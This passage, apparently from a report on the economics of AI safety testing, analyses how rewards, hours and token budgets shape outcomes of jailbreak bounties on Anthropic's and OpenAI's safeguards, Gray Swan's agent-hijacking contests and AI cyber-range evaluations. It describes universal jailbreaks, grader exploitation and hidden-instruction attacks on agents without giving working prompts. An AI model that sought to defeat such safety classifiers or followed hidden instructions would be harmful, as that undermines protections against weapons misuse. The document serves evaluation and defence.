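where σ is the standard deviation of a best score. If scores follow the Gumbel distribution used earlier, σ is 1.28 scale units. With an effort elasticity of 0.2, δ is 0.46 units and the organiser needs about 120 contests at each prize. With an elasticity of 1, δ is 2.3 units and five would do.

Randomising the reward for each task within one event would be cheaper, and Hack The Box's events already contain dozens of tasks. But entrants would tend to move to the better-paid tasks, as Google's bug hunters seem to have done, so the experiment would overstate the effect of a larger prize for the whole contest.

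## What bounties on AI safeguards show

Effort is easier to measure in bounties on AI safeguards than in capability contests, because the developer can count every query participants send. Anthropic has also estimated how many hours people worked. None of these programmes isolates the effect of the reward, because something else also changed whenever a developer raised it. But they show how much work particular rewards attracted and, in one case, what a bounty missed.

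### Anthropic's first programme

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. The safeguards were classifiers, AI models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

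About 800 people applied. Anthropic used another of its models to score applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken AI systems before. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Measuring the search by invitations would therefore more than double its apparent size.

The payment rose with the number of questions answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the key information as an average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

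Participants sent in 113 reports over two months. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, mostly because they were invalid or on the wrong subject. None of the others answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. These partial scores are more informative than the fact that nobody won, because they show how far the best attempts fell short.

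The outcome also depended on which questions Anthropic chose. Only four reports got past the safeguards on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest. If Anthropic had asked ten questions like the easiest one, someone might have won with the same prize and effort.

One report seemed to answer everything, but a fault in how Anthropic had set up the system had let participants receive a short stretch of text after the classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak. That is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, though an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

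The null result also applies to a prototype that Anthropic could not have sold, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. A later version refused far less, and Anthropic had to test it separately.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may have limited what people looked for. Participants were paid for an answer once it was half as detailed as one given without safeguards, so they had no financial reason to improve it further. With sufficient incentives, they might have found more powerful attacks. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading that determined payment, and many of their answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

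### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Sharma and colleagues put the mean estimate at 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the bottom of that range. They combined the system's logs with a survey to make the estimate, because nobody timed the participants.

The logs record when each person sent a query. Sharma and colleagues divided time into slots of equal length and treated a person as working throughout any slot in which they sent at least one query. They then multiplied the number of these slots by the slot length to get the total hours.

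The estimate of time worked depends heavily on slot length. Suppose someone sends queries at 9:02, 9:10 and 11:40. With half-hour slots, two slots contain a query, so the estimate is one hour. With five-minute slots, three contain a query, so the estimate is 15 minutes.

To choose the slot length, Anthropic surveyed participants during the programme, paying $50 per response regardless of the hours reported. Sharma and colleagues picked the length that best matched the logs of 69 respondents to their reported total hours, then applied it to everyone. The estimate therefore allows for a typical amount of thinking away from the screen, but it is too high if respondents exaggerated, as Sharma and colleagues warn they may have. Automated queries made little difference, since leaving out the fastest traffic changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

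The interval is wide because the method did not predict new people's hours very well. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly fitted the slot length to 45 of the respondents and used it to predict the total for the other 24. To include the true total 90% of the time, they had to use a range that in theory should have included it 99.9% of the time.

The top of the interval is 2.3 times the bottom. At an elasticity of 0.2, a prize ten times as large multiplies effort by only 1.58, so an estimate this rough could miss the whole effect even if two programmes differed only in prize size.

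### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic then opened an improved version of the system to the public for a week from 3 February 2025. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results. Users had to get past eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

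Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged the team's method to be universal and another participant's to be borderline universal.

The prize may not have caused the successes. They came three or four days after it was announced, but by then people had also had longer to work. In one of Anthropic's later programmes, the people who found universal jailbreaks reported needing 27 hours on average. Somebody who started the demo on the first day and worked five hours a day would reach 27 hours on the sixth day, even without a prize. The demo also opened on a Monday, so if the opening day counts as the first, the successes came on a Saturday and a Sunday, when people with jobs have more time.

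Anthropic's logs could provide some evidence that the prize had an effect if the number of serious users, or the hours each worked, rose sharply after the announcement and stayed high. A rise from one day to the next would still be hard to interpret, because news of the demo was spreading at the same time.

Comparing the demo with the first programme doesn't help either. The top reward was $20,000 instead of $15,000, and this time somebody won, but Anthropic had changed the classifiers so that they refused far fewer harmless requests. It had also changed the questions and let anyone take part. An automatic grader told users almost immediately whether an answer had passed, whereas participants in the first programme had one chance to resubmit. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test an answer by trying to follow it. (The classifiers stayed the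 same throughout the demo, so a change in the defences cannot explain why the successes came late in the week.)

Participants found no universal jailbreak in the first programme and one in the demo, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. If universal jailbreaks had been equally easy to find in the first programme, its 4,720 hours would have produced 1.3 on average, and none 28% of the time.

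Those 339 people each passed at least one question, but 13,960 users tried the demo and spent over 10,000 hours on it in total. Anthropic left out the rest to focus on people with some jailbreaking experience. This makes sense if most of the others were only curious, but it also leaves out capable people who tried hard and failed at the first question. An evaluator who wants to know how much work a success takes has to count the hours spent on failed attempts too, so the right number is probably between 3,700 and 10,000 hours.

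### What an hour of work earned

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first programme, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. It paid $55,000 in the demo, $25,000 more than it had promised, because it decided afterwards to reward the other two successful participants.

| Programme | Paid | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme, mean estimate | $95,000 | 4,720 | $20 |
| First programme, ends of the interval | $95,000 | 3,242 to 7,417 | $13 to $29 |
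| Demo, people who passed a question | $55,000 | 3,700 | $15 |
| Demo, all users | $55,000 | over 10,000 | under $5.50 |

People in the demo could not have expected even $15 an hour. The prizes Anthropic had announced come to about $8 an hour, and there was no prize during the first two days. The $15 figure is also an average. Four entries won all the money, and the other 335 people got nothing.

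The earlier examples valued an hour of skilled work at $100. At that rate, the first programme received $472,000 worth of work for $95,000. Some participants probably valued their time at much less, and some worked for the challenge or for their reputations. Others may have expected to win more than they did. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, so it could have paid far more if the system had been weaker. Pay per hour in a bounty therefore depends partly on the safeguards, and stronger safeguards lower it even when the advertised reward is large.

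Theory suggests that people will put in no more work than the prize is worth, yet these participants may well have put in several times as much. An evaluator can therefore give a null result somewhat more weight than if participants had stopped once their work matched the prize's value. But the average active participant in the first programme worked for only about 26 hours, slightly less than the 27 hours that successful attackers later needed on a similar system. Many people may have given up before they had a good chance of succeeding.

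### Higher rewards and new terms

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty, on classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top reward was now $25,000 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Later that month Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how four successive systems fared in bounties of this kind. It counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The systems received different amounts of testing, so the paper divides this count by the number of queries to get a discovery rate.

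| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. The two-stage system saves money by using a cheap classifier to select which conversations go to a better one. The production system is an even cheaper version of this design.

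Four attacks on the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, as did one on the exchange classifier. None of the attacks on the production system got answers to all eight. The exchange classifier attack took its finder 100 hours. If each finder earned the full $25,000, the 27-hour attacks paid about $930 an hour and the 100-hour one paid $250. Both rates are far above the first programme's $20 average, which may be why professionals stay interested.

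The discovery rate falls from each system to the next, but the counts are tiny and the confidence limits, calculated later under statistical corrections, are wide. Even if the production system had been no better than the last-generation one, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

The terms of the bounty also changed partway through. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model, which partly addressed the worry that participants would stop at half the detail. At the same time, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their marking guides for practice, and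 stopped using credits to limit queries.

Some of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. Participants had more to gain from a complete success, and the practice material improved the quality of their submissions. Other changes could have lowered the discovery rate without making the system any safer. An attack that gets six answers out of eight counts as a high-risk vulnerability, but it now earned less than before, so fewer people would want to work on such an attack or report it. People also send more queries per idea when queries are free, which increases the denominator of the discovery rate.

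The exchange classifier under the old terms and the two-stage system under the new terms had almost the same discovery rate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that they are about equally robust. But the two-stage system could be weaker, if the cut in pay for partial successes lowered its discovery rate, or stronger, if the extra money and practice material raised it. We can't tell from the published rates which is true.

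Hours are similarly hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system. They used the same general method as for the first programme but set the slot length at five minutes, so the figure can't be compared directly with that programme's 4,720 hours. The estimate implies 114 queries an hour, or one every 32 seconds. Either many participants were using software to send queries, or the short slots left out much of the time people spent thinking. Hours at the keyboard will also become a poorer measure of effort as software does more of the work.

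### What the bounty missed

No bounty attack got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

This is the clearest example so far of a bounty result that would have misled anyone who read it as a limit. The programme offered up to $35,000, participants sent 569,000 queries, and five of them found high-risk vulnerabilities. But other people found a universal jailbreak that the participants missed. In Kaur's terms, q₁ (the chance that the testers find a flaw that exists) was clearly below 1, although one case can't show by how much.

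The example doesn't prove that a larger reward would have been enough. The experts may have had better tools, more relevant experience or more time. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours the experts worked or how much they were paid. If the tools made the difference, a bigger prize would have helped only if it had persuaded someone with similar tools to enter or an existing participant to build them. Paying a few experts directly, alongside the bounty, might have cost less than raising the prize.

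The number of reported successes can also depend on the account. In its summary of the research, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation of classifiers, found in a bug bounty. Cunningham and colleagues count four against their version of that system. Anthropic also says there that nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the final system, but does not mention the experts who broke the two-stage system that came before it.

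Breaking the safeguards doesn't always give an attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less, and a bounty that pays for detailed answers gives people a reason to look for them.

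### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic ran another bounty before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on it, far fewer than in the earlier programmes, and found no universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks were found at the same rate as in the 2025 demo, one per 3,700 hours, then 1,000 hours of searching would find none 76% of the time. The comparison is crude because both the defences and the attackers' tools had changed, but it suggests that the bounty alone was not strong evidence that the safeguards were robust.

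The bounty was only part of the testing. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. They found no universal jailbreak either. Most of these people were probably working for a salary or a contract, so prize size is a poor guide to how hard they tried. Their work strengthens the bounty's null result, provided the testers weren't all trying the same things.

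Days after the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. The dispute shows why a bounty has to define success in advance. The two sides would have had much less to argue about if they had agreed on a set of questions and a grader.

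Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and has drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the method. On the last factor, a method that is already public scores highest, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps secret, scores zero.

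The severity rating takes effort into account, which is sensible for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw. But a bigger bounty may lead people to find jailbreaks that take months of work, and those will score lower on the effort item than the ones a small bounty turns up. Someone who looked only at average severity might think the safeguards had improved, when the searchers had become more persistent. A jailbreak's score can also rise later if the method leaks.

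### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards on biological risks. For ChatGPT agent, and later for GPT-5, participants had to get answers to ten questions. The first person to do this with a single prompt would earn $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would earn $10,000 (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025).

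Several prompts would presumably be enough for a real attacker. Offering two and a half times as much for a single prompt directs people towards the harder problem, and if nobody solves it, several prompts together might still work. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this in Anthropic's first programme by also adding up each person's successes across all their reports.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the reward at $25,000 but reduced the number of questions from ten to five. That could have made more difference than changing the reward. If a method has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of clearing ten questions and a 33% chance of clearing five, so its expected payoff roughly triples. The increase would be smaller if OpenAI chose harder questions.

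In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6, and made the bounty an ongoing private programme. The earlier example of a bounty as a search suggests roughly what this might achieve. The participant in that example initially gave the system a 50% chance of being breakable, and would give up after about 69 hours for $25,000 and after about 109 hours for $50,000. For an evaluator with the same starting beliefs, a null result would lower the probability that a universal jailbreak exists from 50% to 20% with the smaller reward and to 10% with the larger. Participants who expect a rival to succeed first would stop sooner, since under the April terms only the first success earned the full amount.

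OpenAI's July announcement did not include how many people had taken part, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that, under the April terms, covers all their prompts and findings. There are good reasons not to publish a working method for getting dangerous biological information out of a model, but the numbers of participants, hours and successes would give an attacker nothing useful. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether everyone failed or someone succeeded and OpenAI quietly fixed the flaw, and they cannot check whether doubling the reward made any difference.

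Fifty thousand dollars is still well below the $172,000 maximum that Pogorelec reports for flaws in OpenAI's ordinary software. Someone who can do both kinds of work might reasonably choose to look for software flaws, especially since a software bounty can pay for many separate flaws.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh that tests AI models for developers, runs a public site called the Arena where people compete for money by getting models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day.

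The prizes have grown since then. Gray Swan offered $171,800 in a 2025 contest. Another contest, which researchers wrote up in 2026, had 464 participants. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest contest, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents came across while working. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November.

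If the October contest had also drawn 464 equally matched people, each could have expected about $650 before costs. Dividing the prize among all of the roughly 15,000 members of Gray Swan's online community would be misleading, since 464 is only 3% of that number. Like Anthropic's 405 invitations, the membership count is a better measure of interest than of work done.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk. Early contestants needed only to fool a chatbot, and the best of them was a lawyer in Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical skill. The community itself hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson said it would have if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people involved.

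This is one executive's impression, though Gray Swan is well placed to notice. If it is right, the same prize buys less effort each year. The prize rose 75%, from $171,800 in 2025 to $300,000 in 2026. In a Tullock contest with linear costs, total effort is proportional to the prize divided by the cost of a unit of effort, so contestants would do less useful work for the larger prize if that cost rose by more than 75%. Having fewer contestants would reduce total effort a little further. If successful attacks become rarer over a series of contests with rising prizes, the cause could therefore be stronger safeguards, a shortage of good attackers, or both.

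Gray Swan is trying to enlarge the pool by running beginners' challenges, offering training certificates, and inviting the best performers to join its paid testing work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. For some participants, the chance of future work may be worth more than the prize, as reputation was in the earlier example.

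A large number of successful attacks can also be less informative than it looks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be the same attack repeated. Bugcrowd had the same problem when many newcomers joined in 2020. An organiser who pays for every success will get many copies of whatever worked first. Paying extra for new methods would put more of the money into searching parts of the system that other contestants haven't tried.

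## What happens when computing time is the effort

Developers charge for AI models by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. An evaluator can therefore buy effort instead of offering a prize and hoping that people work harder for it. The evaluator gives a model the same tasks with a larger token budget and plots the success rate against the tokens used. Because the model, the tasks and the scaffold stay the same, the curve isolates the effect of effort better than a series of contests can. But it covers only effort that can be bought as tokens, and some of the largest early gains came from people's ideas.

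### Early gains from better tools

Five weeks of in-house work raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF, a set of fairly easy hacking challenges, from 40% to 92%. In Google's Project Naptime, researchers gave a model the kind of tools that human security researchers use, such as a debugger, and it scored 100% and 76% on two of Meta's tests of whether models can exploit memory errors in software. Meta had reported scores of 5% and 24%. Anyone who treated the original scores as ceilings would have underestimated what was achievable by at least 52 percentage points. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would have.

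These tests have become too easy for newer models. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), most successes on InterCode came within 2.5 million tokens, and gains slowed sharply after 150,000. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks in its own hacking suite nearly every time with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest takes a person 12 hours. To find the limits of such models, AISI now uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together.

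### How success rises with the budget

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, published tests with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025 larger budgets had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

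Repeated attempts can produce a similar curve. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system. AlphaCode's accuracy was close to 0% on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, so the second 15 points took a thousand times as many attempts as the first 15.

The earlier explanation for logarithmic growth was that each attempt is a draw from the same distribution. AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers another explanation, based on 289 software and hacking tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets the agent complete longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish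 between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from true inference scaling, where using more compute on the same task improves the result.

Evaluators need to know which effect they are seeing to decide how to divide a budget. AISI's range The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A hundred failed attempts at 10 million tokens each would therefore be almost no evidence that a model can't finish the range, while ten failures at 100 million tokens each would use the same total and be much stronger evidence.

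*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of task under one protocol. Models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of memory and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table includes the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated from the published averages.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold budget | Models still improving at the limit |
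|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | some |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | most newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | one or two of six |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

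TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the limit. The FrontierMath gain is close to the 11.5 points that ten times the effort added on the earlier invented test. If a prize ten times as large led entrants to buy 1.58 times as many tokens (an elasticity of 0.2), the average FrontierMath score would rise by about 2.3 points and the average SWE-Bench Pro score by about 0.2. With an elasticity of 1, which is more plausible for something people buy at a fixed price, the gains would be about 12 points and 1 point. These are averages over models that differed a lot, so an evaluator should measure how much the score rises with more tokens for the model being evaluated.

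Newer models generally gain more from a larger token budget. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, on which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the strongest models in its July 2026 analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. A correction for effort based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

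### Whether the curves had flattened

McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's results for 71 hacking challenges and classified all ten models as still improving at 50 million tokens. Their standard is low, however. It requires only that the last doubling of the token budget add at least 0.3 percentage points to the success rate, or 1 point per tenfold increase. With five attempts at each challenge, two more successes during that doubling, out of 355 attempts, would be enough. Models solved 8% of tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, which is better evidence that large budgets matter.

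A flat curve can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models had both levelled off by 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, was probably stuck, while the newest, a version of Mythos Preview, was completing most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was still improving at the limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That version failed on a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the equipment. Its failure was therefore no evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems. The newer version later solved both ranges.

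Some plateaus disappear with more data. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr reports that scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, seemed to level off between 12 and 20 attempts but kept rising when researchers collected more data. Models can also stop before their time runs out. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to improve another model, but several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. An evaluator who reports the computing time allowed instead of the time used overstates the effort, just as Anthropic would have if it had measured effort in its first jailbreak bounty by the number of invitations.

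METR (2026) checks for this by plotting scores against tokens used. When it saw no clear plateau for Claude Opus 4.5 at 8 million tokens in one scaffold, it repeated the measurement with 32 million. But running out of tokens doesn't prove that a model needed more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one unnamed model hit the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench challenges it failed, yet a much higher limit hardly raised its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that using more compute helped on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive security work.

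Evaluators produce most of these curves by running the model for a long time and then checking what it had achieved by each point. As METR notes, an agent that expects to work for a day may choose a different strategy from one that expects to work for a week. The early part of a long run may therefore understate what the agent could have done with a small budget, which would make extra tokens look more valuable than they are.

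### What recent attacks cost

AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Palisade's $7,500 prize pool would have paid for about 750 of them. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI prices for a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range: roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the range, but their prices differ so much that a token budget is a poor substitute for a dollar budget. The price of one Opus attempt would buy about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

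In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is a lower bound on capability under those conditions.

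Some attacks cost far more to find. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, nearly 600 times the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which had looked like strong evidence that no such attack existed.

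Almost any bounty would justify spending $168 on an attack, but someone who thinks $100,000 of computing has a 1 in 2 chance of success would need a reward above $200,000 to expect a profit. OpenAI's $50,000 biology bounty would not cover that computing even if success were certain. If finding a jailbreak cost as much as finding the HAWK attack, the bounty going unclaimed would mostly reflect the size of the reward.

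*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues) compared token costs with real rewards. It tested agents on 40 flaws for which bounty programmes had paid between $10 and $30,485, and scored each agent by the rewards for the flaws it found. Five agents built on models from early 2025 found flaws worth $5,855 in total and used about $568 of tokens. OpenAI's Codex found flaws worth $2,400 and used $70 of tokens, while an agent using GPT-4.1 used $44 and found nothing.

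A tenfold return suggests that small rewards are enough to attract people who already have such agents. But the figure is based on seven successes, some of which may be the same flaw found by different agents, and it excludes the cost of setting up the systems. Bounty size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because companies pay more for flaws that could do more damage, whether or not those flaws are harder to find.

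### How falling prices age a null result

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the HAWK attack followed this trend, its cost would fall from $100,000 to about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two.

A null result from a fixed budget therefore goes out of date. Suppose evaluators spend B dollars on a task without success, when success would have cost C dollars. If costs fall 13-fold a year, B dollars will be enough after

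t = ln(C/B) / ln 13

years. If the task would have cost ten times the evaluators' budget, this takes about 11 months. If it would have cost a hundred times as much, it takes about 22 months. The evaluators don't know C, but they can decide how large a margin they need and repeat the test before it runs out.

When bounty hunters spend mostly on computing, a fall in costs has the same effect as a larger prize. Under the stopping rule for bounties, if the cost of an attempt falls 13-fold in a year, a $15,000 bounty justifies as much searching as a $195,000 bounty did a year earlier. A company that keeps its reward unchanged may therefore receive more discoveries even if its safeguards are no weaker.

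Epoch AI's estimate covers all available models, including new ones, so the formula suits a claim such as "nobody can do this with AI for $10,000". A claim about one model should become outdated more slowly, through price cuts and better scaffolds. The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

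Sometimes a null result goes out of date sooner than the formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and a successor then solved it for $168. Extrapolating a steady decline in price would not have predicted this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent. For an older model, C may be so large that no realistic budget would be enough.

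### What more computing time cannot replace

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its limit, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR ran each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts should have solved 98% of the tasks. The tasks GPT-5 never solved needed something other than another attempt of the same kind, such as a longer run, a better tool or a new idea.

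Knowing where to look can help more than a larger budget. In BountyBench, the GPT-4.1 agent spent $44 and succeeded on none of the 40 tasks when it had to find a flaw itself. When Zhang and colleagues described the flaw and asked for a working attack, the same agent spent $5.49 and succeeded on 55% of them. An expert wouldn't usually start with a full description, but a hint also helped. The five agents found flaws worth $10,275 when they were told only what type of weakness to look for, compared with $5,855 without the hint.

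More attempts also help less when nobody can tell which one worked. METR quotes research showing that common ways of choosing among a model's answers stopped improving after several hundred samples when there was no automatic checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, and 9 points when it did not. A hacker can quickly find out whether an attack works, but someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory. The steep curves for hacking may therefore not carry over to biology.

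In July 2026, METR (2026) compared spending on agents with spending on people in the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The two strongest agents, which used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real progress at first, but METR estimated that the budget at which people became better value was no more than about $3,000. The apparent improvements from two older models were due to noise in the timings.

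METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running it twice does not double the gain. The estimates of human costs are rough, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. But if the pattern holds for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator with $20,000 could spend the first few thousand dollars on tokens and get more from the rest by paying people with different ideas than by buying more tokens.

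## Statistical corrections for limited effort

An evaluator who knows roughly how much effort went into a contest can try to estimate what more effort would have found. The several methods for doing this, most of them borrowed from other fields, all assume that the extra effort would resemble the effort already made. For AI systems, this assumption is usually their main weakness.

### The rule of three

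Suppose successes arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate after a null result is therefore

λ = 3/T.

Participants in Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. The upper limit on the success rate is 3/4,720, or one per 1,570 hours, so another 10,000 similar hours could still yield about six universal jailbreaks. With the hours at the ends of Sharma and colleagues' interval (3,242 and 7,417), that estimate would be about nine or four, respectively.

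This limit is not a best guess, and the true rate may be zero. A more central figure is 0.69/T, the rate at which a null result would have had a 50% chance. That is one success per 6,800 hours, or about 1.5 successes in another 10,000 hours.

The rule also assumes that each hour is an independent try. If the 183 active participants used only 20 different approaches, the evaluator has closer to 20 independent trials than 4,720. The exact upper limit for 20 failed trials is 14%, so up to one in seven new approaches might work.

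### Small counts

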